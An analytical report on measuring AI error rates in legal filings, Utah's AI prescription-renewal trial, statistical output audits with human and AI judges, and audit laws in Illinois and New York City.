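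The share s is just as uncertain. An opponent with a lawyer has good reason to look up the cases in a brief, but one without a lawyer may not know how. Some judges ignore false citations instead of writing about them. Charlotin says his coverage is strongest for the United States because its court records are easier to get, so a comparison between countries would partly reflect access to records.

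Growth in AI use also affects the trend. The count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If AI-assisted filings doubled over the same period and courts noticed the same share of errors, the error rate fell by 59%. But if judges had tired of writing about false citations, the rate might not have fallen at all.

Researchers have done a proper count of false references in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. Because the audit checked the papers themselves instead of relying on complaints, it could find false references that nobody had noticed.

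### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges and arbitrators appear in the database too. Charlotin's entry for *Payne v. State*, a Georgia case, lists a prosecutor and a judge as the AI users, along with two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. In May 2026 the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order, sent the case back, and imposed sanctions that included a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In April a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented cases and an invented scholarly work. India's Supreme Court was meanwhile looking into an allegation that a company tribunal in Mumbai had cited judgments that nobody could find.

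A false citation in an order does more direct harm than one in a brief, because the order binds the parties unless someone challenges it. The parties may not know to check the citations. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that judges have been testing an AI tool without telling the people whose cases they use it on.

Court orders had errors before AI, so AI's errors should be compared with those in orders that people write and review themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had ruled for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced it, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.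 With a sample of 188, the true rate of major defects could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. In the paper's experiment, an AI assistant cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% on requirements that involved searching many documents. A court that rejected AI because of cases like *Payne* might therefore keep a process that produces more errors, most of which nobody would notice because the debtors weren't there.

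### What courts could collect

A court could estimate what share of its filings contain invented cases by checking a random sample. It might draw 1,000 briefs a year and use software to look up every case they cite, with a clerk confirming each apparent failure. If 10 briefs contained an invented case, the rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The court should sample whole briefs and count faulty briefs rather than faulty citations, because a person who cites one invented case often cites several. Clerks could also read the cited passages in 100 of the briefs to look for misquotations and misread holdings, which the lookup can't find, though this would take far longer per brief.

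Running the same check on briefs from before 2022 would give a human baseline. That baseline would be above zero, since GPT-5 found more than ten citation mistakes that human authors had missed in briefs from 2012 to 2021. The main obstacle is that many opinions are available only through paid services. Liu and colleagues want courts to make all opinions free, and suggest screening filings automatically when they arrive. Screening would prevent more harm than sampling, but a court that does both should take its sample before screening, or it will measure only the errors the software missed.

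Most proposals would not produce an error rate. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions proposals to make people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite and to make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. Attaching copies would make checking easier, and central reporting would give a better count of sanctions but not of filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new Florida rule requiring filings to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a similar proposal from the State Bar of California. Both apply regardless of how the lawyer found the case.

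None of this requires anyone to disclose AI use. A court needs disclosure only to compare AI-assisted filings with others, and disclosure rules are more contentious. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. A common objection is that lawyers are already responsible for everything they sign, so a special rule for AI adds paperwork but no duty. Lawyers also object that "AI" is hard to define now that research services and word processors include it, and that disclosure may reveal how they prepared a case and make judges more suspicious of an honest lawyer's brief.

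These objections apply most strongly to putting a statement on the public record in every case. A court could instead ask only the people whose filings are in the random sample, after their cases have ended, and keep the answers out of the file. It could ask whether a chatbot or research tool suggested any of the citations, which is easier to answer than whether the filer used AI. Some people would still answer falsely, particularly if they feared a penalty, so the court would have to promise not to use the answers against them.

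## Utah's staged trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah may let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, depending on its track record. Few regulators have tied an AI system's autonomy so directly to its record. Since January 2026, residents have been able to request a renewal for $4 from the system, which is run by the company Doctronic. At first, doctors check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. After a set number of cases, they may check renewals afterwards instead, and later they may check only a sample.

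### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the trial. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but the state agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Doctronic's system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

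The agreement lists 192 medicines, including contraceptives, blood thinners, vitamins, and drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The agreement excludes controlled substances. The list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

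A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. The patient then answers the system's questions about what the medicine is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, the system approves the renewal.

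Otherwise it must escalate the case to a physician. It has to do this when the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, when other information conflicts, when the case is too complex, or when the patient may be having complications from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The original agreement set out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
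|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later ones | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement set the threshold for phase two at 250 patients in total, but the state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the threshold as the first 250 patients, while Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 decisions in each drug class. Under the agreement, physicians review every phase-two renewal and sampling starts only in phase three, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase two will sample 10% of cases.

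The new rule is much stricter. If its groups are the nine classes of medicines in the agreement, physicians must review 250 prescriptions in each class, or 2,250 in total, before the whole list reaches phase two. Under the old rule, blood thinners could have moved to phase two after physicians had reviewed only a few requests for them. Even under the new rule, the heart and blood pressure class contains about 40 medicines, so 250 reviews would average about six per medicine.

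### Results before and during the trial

Doctronic's application relied on a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this result convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

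It is weak evidence for that purpose. The AI and the clinician agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 81% of cases, so in about 90 of the 500 they disagreed on the diagnosis but still matched on treatment. Many minor illnesses have similar treatments, which makes agreement on treatment easy. Urgent care also deals mostly with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old prescription still suits the patient.

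Fierce Healthcare reports that in the trial's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called 31% overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that is about 66 renewals the first reviewer agreed with, 6 renewals the first reviewer didn't agree with, 19 refusals physicians agreed with, and 9 refusals they considered overly cautious.

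| AI's decision | First physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Don't renew | Agreed | 19 |
| Don't renew | Overly cautious | 9 |

An overly cautious decision takes up a physician's time and may delay the medicine, but a wrong renewal can injure someone. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would probably reduce the 9 overly cautious decisions but might increase the 6 wrong renewals, and physicians would need to review the system again.

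In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the company's reports to the state for January to September. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, physicians flagged safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% the AI recommended for renewal in the earlier data. The two figures may measure different things. For example, a request that fails the identity check might count towards the 2,317 without reaching a recommendation.

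If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, the 13 flagged cases are at least 2.2% of them. Doctronic says the trial has had no adverse events, but in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the medicine. A clean safety record in phase one therefore reflects both the AI's decisions and the physicians' review. At that rate, about 22 renewals like those flagged in every 1,000 would reach the pharmacy in phase two before a physician saw them.

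The cost rule gives a rough idea of whether to drop the advance check. Suppose a review takes $10 of a physician's time and catches half of the unsafe renewals. At an error rate of 2.2%, the review pays for itself if an unsafe renewal does more than about $900 of harm on average. A hospital stay would cost far more, but many unsafe renewals may do no harm. The Utah Office of AI Policy's three-month update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that Doctronic rated none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". A good estimate of the average harm would need ratings from outside the company.

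The trial is also moving slowly, with fewer than 600 renewals completed in nine months. At that rate, reaching 250 in each of the nine classes would take almost three years even if requests were spread evenly, and the less common classes would take longer. The state can grant a 12-month term and up to two extensions. Unless demand grows or other prescriptions count towards the 250, some classes may never leave phase one.

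### How a second reviewer raises the score

Doctronic's most favourable figure is 97% agreement, the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information before approving the renewal.

This way of counting can only raise the score, because only the renewals that the first physician didn't approve got a second review. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91. A second physician reviewed the other 9 and approved 6, bringing the total approved to 97.

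Suppose the second physician had reviewed all 100 and had also approved 91. The share that both approved would be

91% + 91% − 97% = 85%

The same judgements would then give a score of 97% if one approval is enough, or 85% if both are necessary. Requiring only one approval can also make a poor system look good. If each physician independently approved only 80% of a system's recommendations, 96% would still get at least one approval.

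A second opinion is reasonable because physicians sometimes object to sound work, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the second physician usually disagreed with the request for more information. But the procedure corrects only mistaken objections. To find mistaken approvals as well, the company could send a random sample of the 91 to a second physician who doesn't know the first one's decision.

### What 250 clean cases would show

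If physicians had found no errors in 250 renewals, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 3.6% if they caught only a third of the errors.

The evidence is far weaker for a rare problem. Apixaban, a blood thinner, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with ibuprofen. Suppose 1 request in 500 comes from a patient taking both. The chance that 250 requests include no such patient is

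(1 − 1/500)^250 ≈ 61%

So the system would probably reach phase two without having faced the problem once. If one such patient appeared and the system handled the case correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for this interaction would still be 95%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of these cases, the system would have to catch 29 of them without a miss. That would take about 14,500 requests, more than six times the number Doctronic received in nine months.

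A test with made-up patients would provide this evidence much faster. Doctronic already checks prescriptions against a drug-interaction database, which should catch most interactions between the drugs it has listed for a patient. But people can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so it may not appear in pharmacy records. The test should therefore include patients who forget to mention it.

### Data the system cannot see

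In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the service had started. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he often finds patients' health has changed when he sees them after six months.

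Jaiswal and colleagues make the objection more specific in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* critique, summarised by Nonalgorithmic. They note that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Without that access, its rules cannot escalate a case based on information in those records.

Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since a doctor prescribed metformin, a diabetes drug. A blood test shows the decline, but the patient hasn't heard the result. The pharmacy record shows the usual dose, and the patient reports feeling well. The system asks whether patients have had the right tests, and this patient can truthfully say yes. The system finds no conflict and approves the renewal.

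A physician who reviews only the information the AI gathered would probably approve the renewal too. The case would then count as agreement and raise the system's score. Neither the 91% nor the 97% can reveal errors of this kind, because the AI and the reviewer lack the same information. More reviews of the same sort would not find them. Someone would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

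### The state's reply

The Utah Department of Commerce rejected a suspension in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the day after the date on the board's letter. The department said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the trial at any time. It also invited the board to examine the data. This is a good answer about phase one, but it does not settle the board's main concern, which was whether physicians should later stop checking renewals in advance.

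In its May memo, the state acknowledged that pharmacy data lack test results, diagnoses and doctors' notes, and that this matters most for long-term illnesses, the kind Doctronic's renewals treat. But it argued that ordinary care often relies on little information too. Clinics process refill requests in queues, telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records.

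These comparisons are fair, but they don't provide a human baseline. According to the memo, data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. Doctronic could measure a baseline by randomly assigning some requests to physicians working without the AI, then having other physicians judge both sets of decisions against full medical records.

The state considered requiring access to a patient's medical record or a free video visit before any renewal. It chose instead to have Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and record why any decline. One reason was that, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memo also links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year, so a stricter rule could also do harm if it kept patients from renewing their prescriptions. In its three-month update, though, the state said it did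 not yet have robust evidence that the trial was benefiting patients.

The memo's other reason, that the list already excludes the drugs for which recent test results matter most, is less convincing. The memo itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and proposes requiring blood tests for patients taking apixaban or the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. It also proposes questions about bleeding before each renewal of several blood thinners, and a physician visit after about 90 days. These safeguards would help in the cases where physicians' agreement with the AI is least informative.

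Responsibility for harm is also disputed. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Such terms give a company less reason to pay for checks. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now says that companies in its programme cannot broadly disclaim liability and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

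The state has also begun an independent review of Doctronic's figures and set up a working group with the medical board. Nonalgorithmic reports that 10 volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are doing the review. Their review will be most useful if they can see the patients' full records, not just the conversations that Doctronic's own physicians judged.

### Newer trials with pass marks

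The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required score for any of these measures. The state can refuse to let a group of medicines advance, but outsiders can't tell what result would lead it to do so. Some newer trials have published thresholds. For Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce lists them as over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000.

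The state announced more trials on 5 October. They include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Three of the new trials could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, also signed agreements to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

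The acne trial goes further than Doctronic's because the AI, made by Nolla Health, can write a first prescription. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, a physician reviews every case after the fact, for up to 500 patients. Later, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

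These pass marks allow more errors than they may seem to. Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Nolla could pass with five in 100, compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. Nolla's looser standard is easier to defend for acne creams than for heart drugs, because a wrong cream usually does less harm.

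Doctronic's five-month results would have failed Legion's 98% test, whether measured by the first reviewer's 91% or the combined 97%. But a system that makes no mistakes could fail too. If physicians object to 3% of sound renewals, it would have only about a 13% chance of receiving four or fewer objections in 250 reviews. A company with such a system would have good reason to add a second reviewer, so a pass mark should come with rules on how many physicians review each case and whose judgement counts when they disagree.

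## Auditing samples of AI outputs

The agreement scores in Utah's prescription trial came from Doctronic's own physicians. In an output audit, someone other than the system's user checks a random sample of outputs to estimate what share of all outputs were wrong.

### How to run an output audit

Suppose the invented clinic's AI system drafts 10,000 letters in three months. The auditor first defines the population, which is the full set of outputs that the result will describe. "Every draft that version 4 produced from January to March" is a usable definition, but "every letter on file" isn't because staff may have deleted the worst drafts. The auditor also has to choose between judging the drafts, which shows how well the system works alone, and judging the letters that patients received, which shows how well the system and its reviewers work together. The auditor should get the list of outputs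 from the system's own log, and the clinic shouldn't know in advance which letters the auditor will pick.

A simple random sample of 400 letters would include only about 40 of the complicated ones, which carry most of the risk. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups and samples some more heavily than others.

| Letters | In population | Checked | Faulty | Error rate |
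|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Complicated | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Reweighting the two groups by their shares of the population gives the overall error rate:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Dividing the 42 faulty letters by 400 would give 10.5%, which is far too high because complicated letters made up half the sample. The 95% interval for the overall rate is about 2% to 5%, much the same as a simple random sample of 400 would give. The estimate for complicated letters is more precise, with an interval of 15% to 26% instead of roughly 10% to 35%. If only 30 letters in the whole batch change the dose of a blood thinner, the auditor should read all 30.

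Reviewers then compare each letter with the patient's file. The auditor should mix in letters written by staff and remove anything that shows who wrote each one, since reviewers may read a letter differently if they know a machine wrote it. The staff letters also serve as the human baseline.

Two reviewers judge each letter separately, and a third settles their disagreements. Suppose each of the first two flags 40 of the 400 letters, and 24 of these are the same. They agree on 368 letters, or 92%, which sounds high. But two people who each flagged 10% of letters at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

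kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A value of 0.56 is a sign that the reviewers need clearer rules about what counts as an error.

Suppose the third reviewer upholds 18 of the 32 disputed flags, 9 from each reviewer. That brings the total to 42 faulty letters, but it excludes any that both of the first two reviewers passed, because the third reviewer never saw those. The overlap between the first two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Each caught 24 of the 33 confirmed faulty letters that the other caught, or about 73%. If they miss errors independently, the sample contains about 45 faulty letters, so both missed about three. The true total is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the other.

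Finally, the reviewers grade each error's severity using written definitions, before they learn which letters came from the AI. The auditor publishes the number of errors in each severity class and reports an uncertainty interval with every rate.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An AI judge could read all 10,000 letters, but the share it flags is not the error rate. It will miss some faulty letters and flag some correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, which is the same thing as its catch rate. Its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. If r is the true error rate, then

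flagged rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. It works equally well for human reviewers if the auditor has measured how often they miss errors and how often they object to sound work.

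Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and flags 6% of the letters. The true error rate is then 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%, and nearly half of the flagged letters are false alarms. Because most letters are correct, this estimate depends heavily on the specificity, as the table shows with the flagged share held at 6%.

| Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.3% |
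| 0.98 | 5.1% |
| 0.97 | 3.9% |
| 0.96 | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.94 | 0% |

Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the estimate only from 3.9% to 3.4%.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the auditor needs a calibration set of outputs that people have already judged. Let the judge flag a share f of n letters. Let s be its sensitivity, measured on a faulty letters, and t its specificity, measured on b correct ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

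[f(1 − f)/n + r²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − r)²t(1 − t)/b] / (s + t − 1)²

With 100 faulty and 200 correct letters in the calibration set, and all 10,000 letters judged, the 95% interval around 3.9% runs from about 1% to 7%. About 94% of the variance comes from having only 200 correct letters. Judging another 10,000 letters would barely help, but calibrating on 2,000 correct letters would narrow the interval to between 2.7% and 5.1%. This auditor should use about six correct letters for every faulty one, under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a calibration set.

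An auditor who can collect 300 human judgements might do better without the AI judge. If people read 300 letters at random and find errors in 3.9%, the interval is about 2 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for the AI judge. Collecting 100 faulty letters for calibration would also mean reading about 2,500 letters, unless the auditor planted errors, which may be easier to spot than real ones. At an error rate of 4%, Lee and colleagues' formula requires a judge to be right about 97% of the time on both faulty and correct outputs before it beats human review alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

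Reusing one calibration set for many audits makes an AI judge more attractive, but it is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an AI judge compare two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with one shared calibration set put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers but did better on Qwen's, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1.38. The published figures imply that the shared correction used the judge's accuracy on Qwen for both models, so the formula divided the 12.7-point gap by about 0.38 (the sum minus 1), which widened it to 33 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and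 making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

The calibration set should also include outputs that the judge passed. In the study of follow-up fixes to agents' code, a person rechecked only the fixes that the model had accepted, so the check could reveal false alarms but not misses. AI judges also find false statements in clinical notes more easily than omissions, so auditors should measure sensitivity separately for each type of error.

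### What Illinois will require

An output audit estimates how often a system is wrong, while a process audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. Illinois will require process audits from 1 January 2028 under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois's audit rule covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The company must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. The auditor's report must cover any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any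 conflicts of interest.

The law doesn't require the auditor to sample ordinary outputs or estimate an error rate. A developer could pass every audit while its model put the wrong dose in 1% of patient letters, so a hospital can't use the audit result to decide whether to check letters. But process audits are better suited to catastrophes, which are far too rare to show up in a sample. They can also reveal whether a company acts on the problems it finds in its own tests.

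Outsiders may not see the full results. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that developers may redact the reports to protect trade secrets or security, and that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted copies. Developers must still describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full reports for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterward.

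It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the Illinois law creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but need AI expertise. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers. Both columnists co-founded an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from a new profession, but the shortage of auditors they describe is plausible.

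### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion. Employers must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The results show that much can go wrong when the audited party controls the process.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and US regulators generally suspect discrimination below that level. The audits therefore examine the tool's outputs without checking whether it chose the right candidates.

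For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. An employer may be exempt if it gives a tool's score slightly less weight than another factor. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean the tools treat groups similarly or that employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

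Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found problems in the data:

- In 16% of the reports the auditor used test data instead of records of real use, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator.
- Employers could rely on data pooled from several companies, so an audit might contain little or nothing about how the tool treated their own applicants.
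- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing.
- Audits counted how many people in each group scored above the median, although employers set their own cut-offs.
- Many reports lacked basic details such as the tool's version, and some employers posted new audits over the old ones.

Missing data can change the result. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and the impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

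The city did little to catch these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible agency reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real, the agency caught at most about 6% of the problems. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

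### Access, independence and cost

Auditors often can't get the data they need. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a voluntary audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The auditor reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test the company's data or models. Under New York's law, auditors largely decide what access they need and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An auditor who asks for less will be cheaper and less trouble for the company that hires them.

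The same problem arises when the developer pays the auditor. Illinois forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. A regulator or insurer could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list, collect a fixed fee from the company, and have someone else recheck part of each sample. Some evidence from finance suggests that oversight helps. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which auditors whom the US audit regulator could inspect did better work than those it could not. Utah has used volunteers, who charge no fee but still depend on the company's records.

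The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is one of several groups that want to make independent AI audits more common. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, and The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that plans pilot audits, not as an auditing firm. Its framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and see limited internal information. At the next, they spend months, interview staff and see internal documents such as unredacted safety cases. This is mostly process auditing, and a clinic could not use it to find out how many of its letters are wrong.

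Members of the US Congress have drafted a bill under which the federal government would license independent organisations to audit large AI developers, and Virginia is studying a similar idea. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that asks hospitals to monitor AI tools after adopting them. This monitoring is closer to output auditing than the developer audits are, but hospitals don't have to publish an error rate.

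Companies often object that audits could expose trade secrets. That concern is weaker for output audits than for process audits, because a reviewer can compare a letter with a patient's file without seeing the model's code or training data. When an auditor needs to test the model itself, each side can withhold some information from the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts, so it can't tune its model to them.

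Privacy is harder to protect in output audits because reviewers have to read the files. A hospital can let auditors work on site under its usual confidentiality rules and publish only counts. It should also combine very small categories, since a report of one error in one rare disease could identify the patient.

The cost is modest for a large user. At 5 dollars a review, reading 400 letters twice and settling 32 disagreements costs about 4,200 dollars, compared with 50,000 dollars to check all 10,000 letters once. A clinic that sent only 500 letters would have to read nearly half of them to get similar precision. Small clinics could share an auditor and combine their results, as long as each also published its own counts.

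### What an audit report should contain

An outsider should be able to recalculate the result and judge whether it applies elsewhere. At a minimum, the report needs to give:

- the task, the system and its version, the period, and whether reviewers judged drafts or finished work;
- the size of the population, the source of the list, and any outputs that the auditor left out;
- the sampling method and, for each group of cases, how many outputs there were, how many reviewers checked, and how many were faulty or impossible to judge;
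- the reference standard and the records that reviewers could see;
- whether reviewers knew the source of each output, how often they agreed, and how the auditor settled disagreements;
- for any AI judge, the raw and corrected rates, and its sensitivity and specificity with the number of cases behind each;
- errors by severity, with the definitions used;
- an interval for each rate, and the range of results if all the unjudged cases were correct or all were faulty;
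- the same figures for people doing the task, or a statement that nobody measured them;
- who chose and paid the auditor, what other business they have together, and what the audited party withheld or redacted.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that regulators keep all audits in a central, machine-readable public archive. Auditors should also register each audit there before drawing the sample. Otherwise a company could commission several audits and publish only the most flattering one.

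## Incident reports and what they can measure

An auditor looks for errors in a sample. An incident report exists only because someone noticed that a particular output or action caused harm, or nearly did, and took the trouble to report it. The number of reports therefore depends on people's attention and willingness as well as on the AI system:

reports = exposure × error rate × chance that someone notices an error × chance that they report it

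Suppose the hypothetical clinic sends 10,000 letters and 3% of them, or 300, contain errors. If patients and staff notice a fifth of the faulty letters and report two-fifths of those, the clinic receives 24 reports. The table lists five ways that number could double by the next quarter.

| What changed | Letters | Error rate | Noticed | Reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 3% | 20% | 40% | 24 |
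| More use | 20,000 | 3% | 20% | 40% | 48 |
| More errors | 10,000 | 6% | 20% | 40% | 48 |
| Closer reading | 10,000 | 3% | 40% | 40% | 48 |
| An easier form | 10,000 | 3% | 20% | 80% | 48 |
| More use, fewer errors, an easier form | 20,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 80% | 48 |

In the last row, reports have doubled even though the system makes half as many errors per letter. A manager who also knows the number of letters can adjust for growth in use, but still can't tell whether a rise in reports comes from more errors, closer reading, or an easier reporting form.

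Reports also misrepresent how common different errors are. A patient whose letter gives the wrong appointment time finds out on arrival, but one whose letter gives the wrong dose may never know. Of the clinic's 300 faulty letters, about 250 have a wrong appointment detail and 50 a wrong dose. If 23 of the 24 reports concern appointments, only one concerns a dose, even though about one in six of the faulty letters has a wrong dose.

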